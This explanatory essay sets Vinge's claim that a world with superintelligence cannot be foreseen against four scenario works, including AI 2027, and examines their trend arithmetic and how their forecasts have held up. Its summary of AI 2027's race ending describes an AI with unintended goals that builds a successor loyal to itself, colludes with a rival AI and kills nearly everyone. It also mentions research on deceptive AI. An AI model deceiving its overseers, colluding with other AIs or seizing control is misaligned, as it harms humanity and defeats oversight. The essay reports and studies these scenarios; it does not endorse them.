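# Detailed scenarios of the world after superintelligence, and the objection that it cannot be foreseen

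## Vinge's claim and the four works it is used against

Between March 2024 and April 2025, four widely read works described in detail what advanced artificial intelligence would do to the world. The first was *Deep Utopia*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, then published the long essay *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. The last was *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors. All four are scenarios in the broad sense that each gives a concrete account of one possible future, which an author may offer as a forecast, a recommendation or a thought experiment.

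The objection to these scenarios starts from an older claim by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a prize-winning science fiction novelist. Vinge's claim is that human models of the world stop working once greater-than-human intelligence exists. Some people go further and conclude that we can learn nothing from detailed scenarios about the world they describe, which is the opacity objection. Vinge died in March 2024, the month *Deep Utopia* came out, so it is others who have used his claim against these works. Vinge himself was much friendlier to scenarios.

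### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its human makers could. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

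Superintelligence and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other. Human researchers might reach superintelligence slowly, with no explosion, and an explosion might run out of easy improvements before reaching superintelligence. The word "singularity" makes this distinction less clear. The EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* entry gives it as another name for the explosion, while Vinge used it for the break that comes when something smarter than a human exists, however it was created.

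### The argument of 1993

Vinge set out his claim most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented that March at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do the same together with their users. Interfaces might link a person to a computer so closely that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

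Vinge argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up and will include creating still more intelligent minds in still less time. He quoted Good's description of an intelligence explosion with approval. He described the result as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge supports this by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can only try things out in the world itself. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would put us in a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He also argued that these machines would not be our tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

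This is mostly an argument about speed, and it gives a reason to expect a great deal of change in a short time. To conclude that people could not *model* the change, we must also assume that we would be to the new minds as animals are to us, unable to follow what they are doing as well as too slow to keep up. Vinge believed that too. He distinguished a mind that thinks like a human, only faster, from a mind that thinks better, and he doubted that speed alone could ever turn the first into the second. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He found it hard to say what the better kind of mind would be like. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after its arrival, his answer began, "I have only analogies to point to".

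### From a black hole to an event horizon

Vinge's worry began with his own fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about an animal with amplified intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, a page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces Vinge's account of the episode from a 1987 book. He concluded from it that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

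By then Vinge had been using the word "singularity" for some years. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. The dictionary's earliest quotation is from his short January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, where he wrote that the coming change would be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

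Vinge took the term "singularity" from the center of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down. The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole from inside which no signal gets out. Physicists can look for a better theory where an existing one breaks down, but no theory lets an outside observer see past a horizon. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said he had borrowed the term for "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. He had never meant that anything becomes infinite. But he also accepted "wall" and "prediction horizon" as part of what he had wanted to convey, so he probably had both images in mind.

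Vinge's 1993 essay does not contain the phrases "event horizon" or "black hole". Its closest phrase is "an opaque wall across the future", which Vinge uses to describe what writers of technically careful science fiction felt when they could extrapolate no further.

The label stuck because of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Annoyed that people were mixing up different ideas, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. He listed Vinge as the only advocate of the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future different in kind and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable", because nobody can predict a superhuman mind's choices without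 being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew where it would move could play at its level.

That argument is tidier than the one Vinge gave in 1993, and closer to Campbell's letter. Vinge's relied on a comparison with animals and did not mention a chess player. The sorting also separates two ideas that Vinge had joined, the intelligence explosion and the opaque wall, which appear within a few paragraphs of each other in his essay. Yudkowsky separated them because, he argued, the three core claims support one another while the three strong claims conflict. For instance, extending today's hardware trends past smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong forms of both the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion.

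Vinge did not object to the label when David Orban put it to him in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and said that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. He then conceded that the point might be moot if humans also became smarter along the way.

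### How much Vinge meant by it

On the strong reading of Vinge's claim, people can know nothing in advance about a world that contains superintelligence. On the weak reading, they can know some general features of that world but not specific events, such as who does what and when.

Vinge alternated between saying that the future after the singularity is unknowable and saying that it is only harder to know. He told Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995) that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a talk to computer professionals, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he said only that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances". But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he said that events past the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm",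 and that this makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition, in any future with a singularity.

Vinge came closest to sorting this out in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. He noted that they had most often criticized the claim of unknowability, which he then split in two. The "mild form" was that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than past progress, and he still thought this "very credible". He admitted that he had an intuition for the "strong version" but no "killer argument". His position had also been softening for five or ten years. He now found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human's, with an enormously better "intuition" working underneath,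 and such a creature seemed fairly imaginable to him.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". This goes a little too far, since Vinge had just said his intuition still favored the strong version, but it seems to fit what he wrote about the future. Even his 1993 essay is full of guesses about the world after superintelligence. It suggests that minds will communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, that pieces of a self will be able to split off and merge, and that plenty of dull jobs will remain for machines of roughly human ability. In 1996 he wrote a short account of a post-human world that works somewhat like a kingdom of bacteria, in which the losers of a competition pass on what they know and carry on. He attached it to his 1998 reply as one "possible flavor of unknowability",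 with a smiley.

If the strong reading is correct, every statement about the world after superintelligence is worthless, even a vague one. If only the weak reading is correct, a detailed scenario loses its dates and named actors first, and some broader statements may survive. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, for example, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably achieve them, without knowing how. Neither reading applies to accounts of the years *before* superintelligence. Vinge thought in 1987 that the best thing writers can do is "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its ...".

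### Vinge's own scenarios

Vinge followed his own advice about writing scenarios, and many of those he wrote have no singularity in them. His 2005 talk describes four futures, one of which is the singularity. In another, civilization depends so completely on semiconductors that their failure brings it down. In a third, hardware stops improving and programmers spend their lives digging through old software. In the fourth, automated policing is universal. Vinge told the audience not to "buy a single grand projection" but to work out a variety of credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each.

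The 2007 talk deals entirely with futures in which nobody works out how to write the software for a thinking machine. Vinge called the period of this failure the "Age of Failed Dreams" and sketched three futures that might follow it, which were a return to nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a cycle of collapse and recovery. He considered the cycle more plausible than the golden age. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe.

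Vinge wanted scenarios to reveal signs of where AI was heading, as one of these exercises shows. In his 1998 reply, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI had never arrived. They might cite a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of the power adds the same fixed amount. He used this law to find such signs, without claiming it was true. If programmers went on specifying large systems step by step, he would bet on stagnation; if the most powerful systems came to look less like engineering and more like biology, he would expect the singularity. Deep learning, in which developers train a network instead of writing out its workings, has since become the main method of AI, which is the second of his signs. Vinge wrote in the same reply that speculating about superhumans was fun and that, if the transition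 turned out to be gradual, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

### The four works

The four works differ in purpose and in how much of each account covers events after the point where Vinge's claim begins to apply.

| Work | Author and date | Kind | Starting assumption | How far past superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Utopia* | Nick Bostrom, March 2024 | Thought experiment | The transition has gone well and technology is close to its limits | Very far, with no date attached |
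| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Advocacy built on a forecast | Trends in computing power and algorithms continue | Up to it and slightly beyond |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Dario Amodei, October 2024 | Hopeful sketch | Powerful AI exists and its dangers have not derailed it | Does not depend on it; covers five to ten years after powerful AI |
| *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, April 2025 | Forecast in story form | AI agents improve until they automate AI research | A few years, in two alternative endings |

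Amodei starts from "powerful AI", his term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs in millions of fast copies. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since "most fields" is not every task and being smarter than a laureate need not mean being much smarter. It is less clear whether Vinge's claim applies to it. In 1993 he wrote of greater-than-human intelligence, which would include powerful AI. By 2007 he was speaking of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which might not. He also found a mind of roughly human depth that runs very fast the least mysterious case. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, described human minds copied into computers and sped up as "only weak superhumanity", since they would seem superhuman to outsiders but would not become much greater within themselves.

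In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes success rather than predicting it. He starts from technological maturity, his term for a state in which control over nature is close to the maximum possible, and asks what people would then do with their lives. A failed forecast cannot refute him, because he makes none. The opacity objection applies to him only if people cannot even reason about what such a life could contain. Vinge reasoned about such a life himself. Toward the end of his 1993 essay, he supposed that humanity had attained its "most extravagant hopes", including immortality, and worked out a difficulty. A mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while a mind that did grow might eventually have little fellow-feeling with the person it had once been.

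## How Situational Awareness and AI 2027 build a future step by step

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both start from measured trends in AI, extend them until AI can do AI research, and argue that progress then speeds up sharply. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* goes only a little past that point, to the effects on industry and war. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, tells the story month by month through 2027 and carries one version of it to 2035.

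### Counting orders of magnitude

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind leading AI models roughly tripled each year, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms added another half an order of magnitude a year, because each year developers could get the same result with about a third of the computing power. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. He adds a further gain from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can work through a long task.

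He then translates these numbers into ability. He judges that AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. He expects a similar increase in inputs to bring a similar jump by 2027, to about the level of an expert AI researcher, which he calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

The inputs are fairly easy to measure, but the school levels assigned to models are impressions. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the comparison of GPT-4 to a bright high-schooler as the first of Aschenbrenner's "leaps of faith". A model that passes hard exams but fails easy puzzles has no obvious school level, which makes it hard to say what the next ten-thousandfold increase in inputs would produce.

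Aschenbrenner does not expect these trends to last. The forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives three reasons: spending cannot keep growing so much faster than the economy, the gains from specializing chips for AI come only once, and researchers will have found many of the easier improvements in algorithms by 2030. His forecast is therefore mainly about this decade. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the decade, progress should be slower afterward for the same reasons.

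### A million times the effort for ten times the speed

Aschenbrenner makes his case for an intelligence explosion in the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expects AI companies to have tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company in 2024. He estimates that research effort would increase about a millionfold, and the AI researchers would soon think faster than people too.

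Situational Awareness assumes surprisingly little return from a millionfold increase in research effort. Fitting a decade of algorithmic progress, which is five orders of magnitude at the old rate, into one year requires research to go ten times faster. Ten is the sixth root of a million, so the increase would be enough even if the speed of progress rose only with the sixth root of research effort, which would be a very poor return.

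Effort may not be what limits research. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. If progress needed thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, a million extra researchers would add nothing. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. He replies that automated researchers could test ideas on small models, avoid the bugs that waste most projects' computing power, and get better at judging which experiments are worth running. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the computing power needed by a factor of three to ten. He also reports a good objection from his friend James Bradbury, that if extra effort matters this much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning should contribute more to progress at the leading companies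 than they do. A likely reason they don't is that they lack computing power, which makes the bottleneck look worse.

He considers several other obstacles. The last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay the tenfold speedup to about 2028 and superintelligence to the end of the decade. New ideas also get harder to find, but he argues that a millionfold increase in effort is far larger than the increases needed to keep progress steady in the past, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were only enough to do the same again. He accepts that the explosion cannot continue forever, but argues that it would run for several more orders of magnitude before it slowed.

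### Industry, growth and war

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, and robots then to automate physical labor. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he finds it plausible that economic growth would reach "the 10s of percent a year". An economy growing 30% a year doubles about every two years and eight months.

Aschenbrenner spends more time on military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition led by the United States defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence fits a century of military development into less than a decade, a country one to three years ahead could have a lead of that size, and he thinks it would be decisive even against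 a rival with nuclear weapons.

The detail stops soon after this. The weapons he names are mostly better versions of existing ones, such as drones, missile defenses and hacking tools. Beyond them he expects "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine", which is close to what Vinge said. His conclusion would follow from any large enough lead in technology, so it does not depend on the list of weapons. It depends more on whether the leading country could build and deploy new weapons as fast as its AI designed them. The other chapters cover datacenters, security, the control of AI systems and a government AGI project that he expected by 2027 or 2028. They are about how countries should get through the transition, with little on how people would live after it.

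### Asking what happens next

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the material into a story. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then what they thought would follow, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments and react to one another, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In a scenario he built the same way in August 2021, Kokotajlo got many things wrong but foresaw models that reason step by step in text, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

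AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI chiefly to speed up its own research. The scenario expresses the speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps with coding | 1.5 |
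| January 2027 | Nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperforms the best human coders, faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The scenario dates each stage by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for how much AI would speed them up.

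AI 2027 takes the experiment bottleneck seriously. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running 30 times faster than a person, yet its progress is only four times faster. The later multipliers come mostly from better judgment about which experiments to run. According to a note in the scenario, multipliers above about 25 assume AI with much better judgment of this kind than the best humans. The whole forecast therefore depends heavily on this skill. If AI learned to code long before it learned to choose experiments, the multiplier could stay near four for a long time.

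AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecasts become less certain over time. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it says the pace could plausibly be five times slower or faster. It compares forecasting beyond October 2027 to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player, but still defends the exercise as a way to plan.

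### Two endings

In AI 2027, signs emerge by October 2027 that OpenBrain's best AI has goals its makers did not intend. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The authors first wrote the branch in which the committee keeps using the AI, because it seemed most plausible to them. They later added the other branch to show how things might go better from roughly the same starting point.

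In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. The AI builds a successor loyal to itself, and by 2028 the successor is superintelligent, trusted and close to running the economy. American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace that serves their own aims. For a while most people live very well, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone because they have become an obstacle to its expansion. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun.

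In the slowdown ending, the same vote goes the other way. OpenBrain shuts the suspect system down and returns to AI whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and does what its overseers want. By 2030 the world has fusion power, little poverty and a federal world government that the United States in effect controls. AI 2027 leaves open whether the small committee in charge of the AI gives up its power. It does not recommend this path either, and it describes the ending's technical assumptions as optimistic.

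Both endings of AI 2027 give less detail about later years. The scenario has an entry for each month of 2027, while the race ending covers 2030 to 2035 in a few paragraphs.

### Checking the robot economy

AI 2027 gives unusually explicit numbers for economic growth after superintelligence. Today's world economy doubles about every 20 years. In the story, growth speeds up by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, which cuts the doubling time to about 7.6 months, so the economy nearly triples every year. This is consistent with AI 2027's estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year if it were cut off from everyone else, and that it doubles faster because it can trade with humans.

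AI 2027 bases its estimate of robot production on existing factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. In its scenario, production reaches a million robots a month during 2028. The conversion resembles that of factories in the Second World War, but is about five times faster because superintelligences guide every worker and supplier.

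*AI 2027* uses rough arithmetic in its notes to argue that a doubling time of under a year is reasonable for a robot economy. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months. However, a car factory assembles steel, batteries and chips made elsewhere. A robot economy would also have to reproduce the mines, mills, chip plants and power stations. With today's technology, reproducing all of these would take longer than five months, but the calculation doesn't show how much longer.

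AI 2027 also draws evidence from biology. Some insects double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria in hours. It imagines artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months, growing about four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy. This is a limit argument, which reasons from what nature allows and doesn't predict what anyone will do. It is a good reason to think that matter can copy itself much faster than human industry does, but it gives no date. AI 2027 compares its authors to the inventors of the steam engine trying to guess the output of a modern car factory.

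In the race ending, robots also seem to spread faster than the scenario's own growth rate allows. If production starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every 7.6 months, it adds roughly 30 million robots by early 2030. By then, in the story, the robot economy has filled its special zones around the world and large parts of the ocean. Thirty million robots could hardly do that, so they would probably have to multiply at something closer to the insects' rate. A slower robot economy would delay the ending by some years but not prevent it.

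### The record so far

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the story's main events, but each thought they would probably come later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they revised their model, which made its median a year and a half later. They have also compared their predictions with events, and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace in February 2026 and about 75% by August. If 75% held throughout, the superhuman coder would arrive around November 2027 instead of March.

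One of the main inputs to *AI 2027* has held up well. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that this length doubled every seven months up to 2024 and has doubled every four months since. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on GreaterWrong, reports METR's later estimate that the length doubles about every three and a half months for recent models, or grows about tenfold a year.

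Other details have gone wrong. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a newer scenario from the same organization, has two competitors trailing by only one month, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead when it was published in early 2026.

It is harder to tell whether AI is already speeding up AI research, because faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced that speedup on their own by finding a better training method.

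More direct evidence that AI helps researchers comes from METR's *Notes*, where Thomas Kwa wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher there could do. That is compatible with the story's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, because it also counts time spent waiting for experiments.

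Forecasts of full automation still vary. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement. A simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 projects 99% automation of AI research by around 2032.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment on Philipp Dubach's website, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to treat AI as a security emergency, but the United States loosened export controls and companies struck commercial deals. The assessment also cites research on deceptive behavior in AI as evidence against his optimism about safety. The difference between computing and politics makes sense because thousands of separate investments produce a fairly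 smooth trend in computing power, while a few people can quickly reverse a policy.

All the graded claims in both works concern the years before superintelligence. The grades are good evidence of how well the authors judge trends in computing and software, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the robot economy or the endings, which depend on decisions by a few governments and on AI that did not exist when the authors wrote.

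### The conjunction problem

A story can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Every further detail makes the whole story less probable, yet details often make it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this even among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its event was a special case of the first.

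Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon refused to tell detailed stories for this reason in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Instead, they looked for outcomes that many different paths lead to, just as eyes have evolved independently many times.

One reply is that the steps are correlated. A world in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027 is also one in which it probably becomes a superhuman researcher soon afterward. This is a good answer to anyone who multiplies the steps' separate probabilities. If ten steps each have a 90% chance on their own, and either all happen or all fail, the chance of all ten is 90%. But the reply doesn't change the calculation above, where each 90% already takes the earlier steps into account. Correlation also means that if AI is slow to learn research taste, every later date in *AI 2027* slips.

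The other reply is better. Many different stories can share one outcome, so the outcome can be likely even if each story is unlikely. Fifty incompatible stories with a 1% chance each, all ending in an AI takeover, would together give a takeover a 50% chance. A reader can drop the committee's six-to-four vote in October 2027 without losing anything important, but needs some reason to think that the other stories end the same way. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario helps a little, since it changes how far ahead the leading company is. But it comes from the same people and shares most of *AI 2027*'s assumptions, so it is only partly independent.

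### A recommendation with predictions attached

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can verify that the other complies. They then spend a decade cautiously making AI safe and spreading its power widely.

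The authors recommend the agreement and predict what would follow if it were made. Even with the delay, they expect the economy to roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans to be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Nobody can grade these figures as an ordinary forecast unless the two governments make the deal.

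## How Machines of Loving Grace and Deep Utopia reason from limits

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* extend trends to estimate when AI will reach each level of ability. Amodei and Bostrom mostly don't address timing. Amodei assumes that powerful AI exists and asks what would still limit it, while Bostrom assumes that people face almost no limits and asks what would still be worth doing.

*Machines of Loving Grace* and *Deep Utopia* both rely heavily on limit arguments, like the argument in *AI 2027* based on how fast living things can multiply. A limit argument can show that something is impossible or must take at least a certain time. It can also show that something is possible, usually by citing an example from nature. It cannot show how soon it will happen, so in *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei has to add his own estimates of speed.

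### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the economic concept of the marginal return to labor, which is the extra output from adding a little more labor while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei applies this concept to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limiting factors.

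| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments depend on earlier ones | Learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little, in general |
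| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behavior of governments | Improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Intrinsic complexity is the least obvious of these limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

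Amodei uses these limits to reject two extreme views. The first is that superhuman AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running experiments take longer than that, however intelligent the designer is. The second is that AI would add very little because data or social factors limit progress. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this concern, though he doubts that they fully believe it. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could order materials and direct laboratory work, as powerful AI could. That is a good reason to reject the second view, but it is compatible with a wide range of speeds.

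### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

To narrow the range, Amodei looks at how biology has advanced. He estimates that major discoveries come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

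The factor of ten is Amodei's judgment, which he supports with history. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Successful projects also often began with little money.

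This is decent evidence that cleverness matters, but there are other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which help with the next one. CRISPR also looks overdue partly because of hindsight. Biologists knew of many other oddities in bacteria, and most probably would not have led to anything as useful.

Amodei is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average, so he doesn't object to the average speed itself. He thinks researchers would need a fixed amount of time for a few rounds of experiments, but could do an enormous amount of work in parallel during that time.

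### What the delay does to a drug

A fixed delay limits how much AI can speed up a process. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including three years of clinical trials that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the other seven years of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.7 years and the whole process takes 3.7 years, which is only about 2.7 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast AI could not get the total below three years.

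Amodei first answers that many discoveries can proceed in parallel. If AI runs ten times as many drug projects at once, ten times as many drugs arrive 3.7 years later. But when researchers must learn from one drug's trials before designing the next, only two complete rounds fit in a decade. Ten times as many trials of the same size would also need ten times as many patients.

He also argues that intelligence can shorten the three years of trials. He says most trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If trials took one year instead of three, the drug in the example would take 1.7 years, almost six times as fast as today.

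This helps most when a good drug works quickly, and least with aging. Amodei expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, but admits that nobody may be able to tell within the five to ten years whether it has. He argues from limits that longer lives are possible, since some turtles live 200 years and drugs have raised the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. He expects a doubling because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. That is weak evidence because, as he notes, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood.

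His hopes for reducing cancer also go beyond the trend he cites, a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. At that pace, a century of progress would still leave the death rate at about 13% of today's, and the 95% reduction he considers possible would take nearly 150 years. Treatments would have to improve faster than they have, perhaps through the drugs he hopes for that catch cancer very early.

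Outside medicine, Amodei is less confident, because human constraints matter more. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing countries grow by 20% a year. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, about $2,000 when he wrote, would then reach roughly $12,400, close to China's level, in ten years if the population stayed the same. Growth of 20% is still far slower than in *AI 2027*, where the world economy nearly triples every year. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, since both sides of a conflict can use it.

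### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics is a useful test of this framework because most of the five limits hardly apply to it. Mathematicians need no cells or patients and little new data, so AI should make fast progress in it. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, though three years earlier it had struggled with elementary school arithmetic. Programming needs no laboratory either, and he wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

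Amodei wrote that AI was improving at similar rates in biological science, but he still treated a century of medical progress in a few years as only a possibility. Better models do not yet mean better medicine, because a new treatment, unlike a proof, needs experiments and trials.

The contrast fits Amodei's account, but it has another possible cause. Computers can check proofs automatically, which gives developers an easy and reliable way to train AI on mathematics. That could put mathematics ahead of biology even if biological experiments were quick.

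None of this tests the factor of ten. Amodei's five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives, and even a very good drug that AI designed in 2026 would probably still be in trials at the end of that year. Success in mathematics is evidence that AI can supply the intelligence his forecast needs, but it is little evidence of how much the five limiting factors would slow medicine.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

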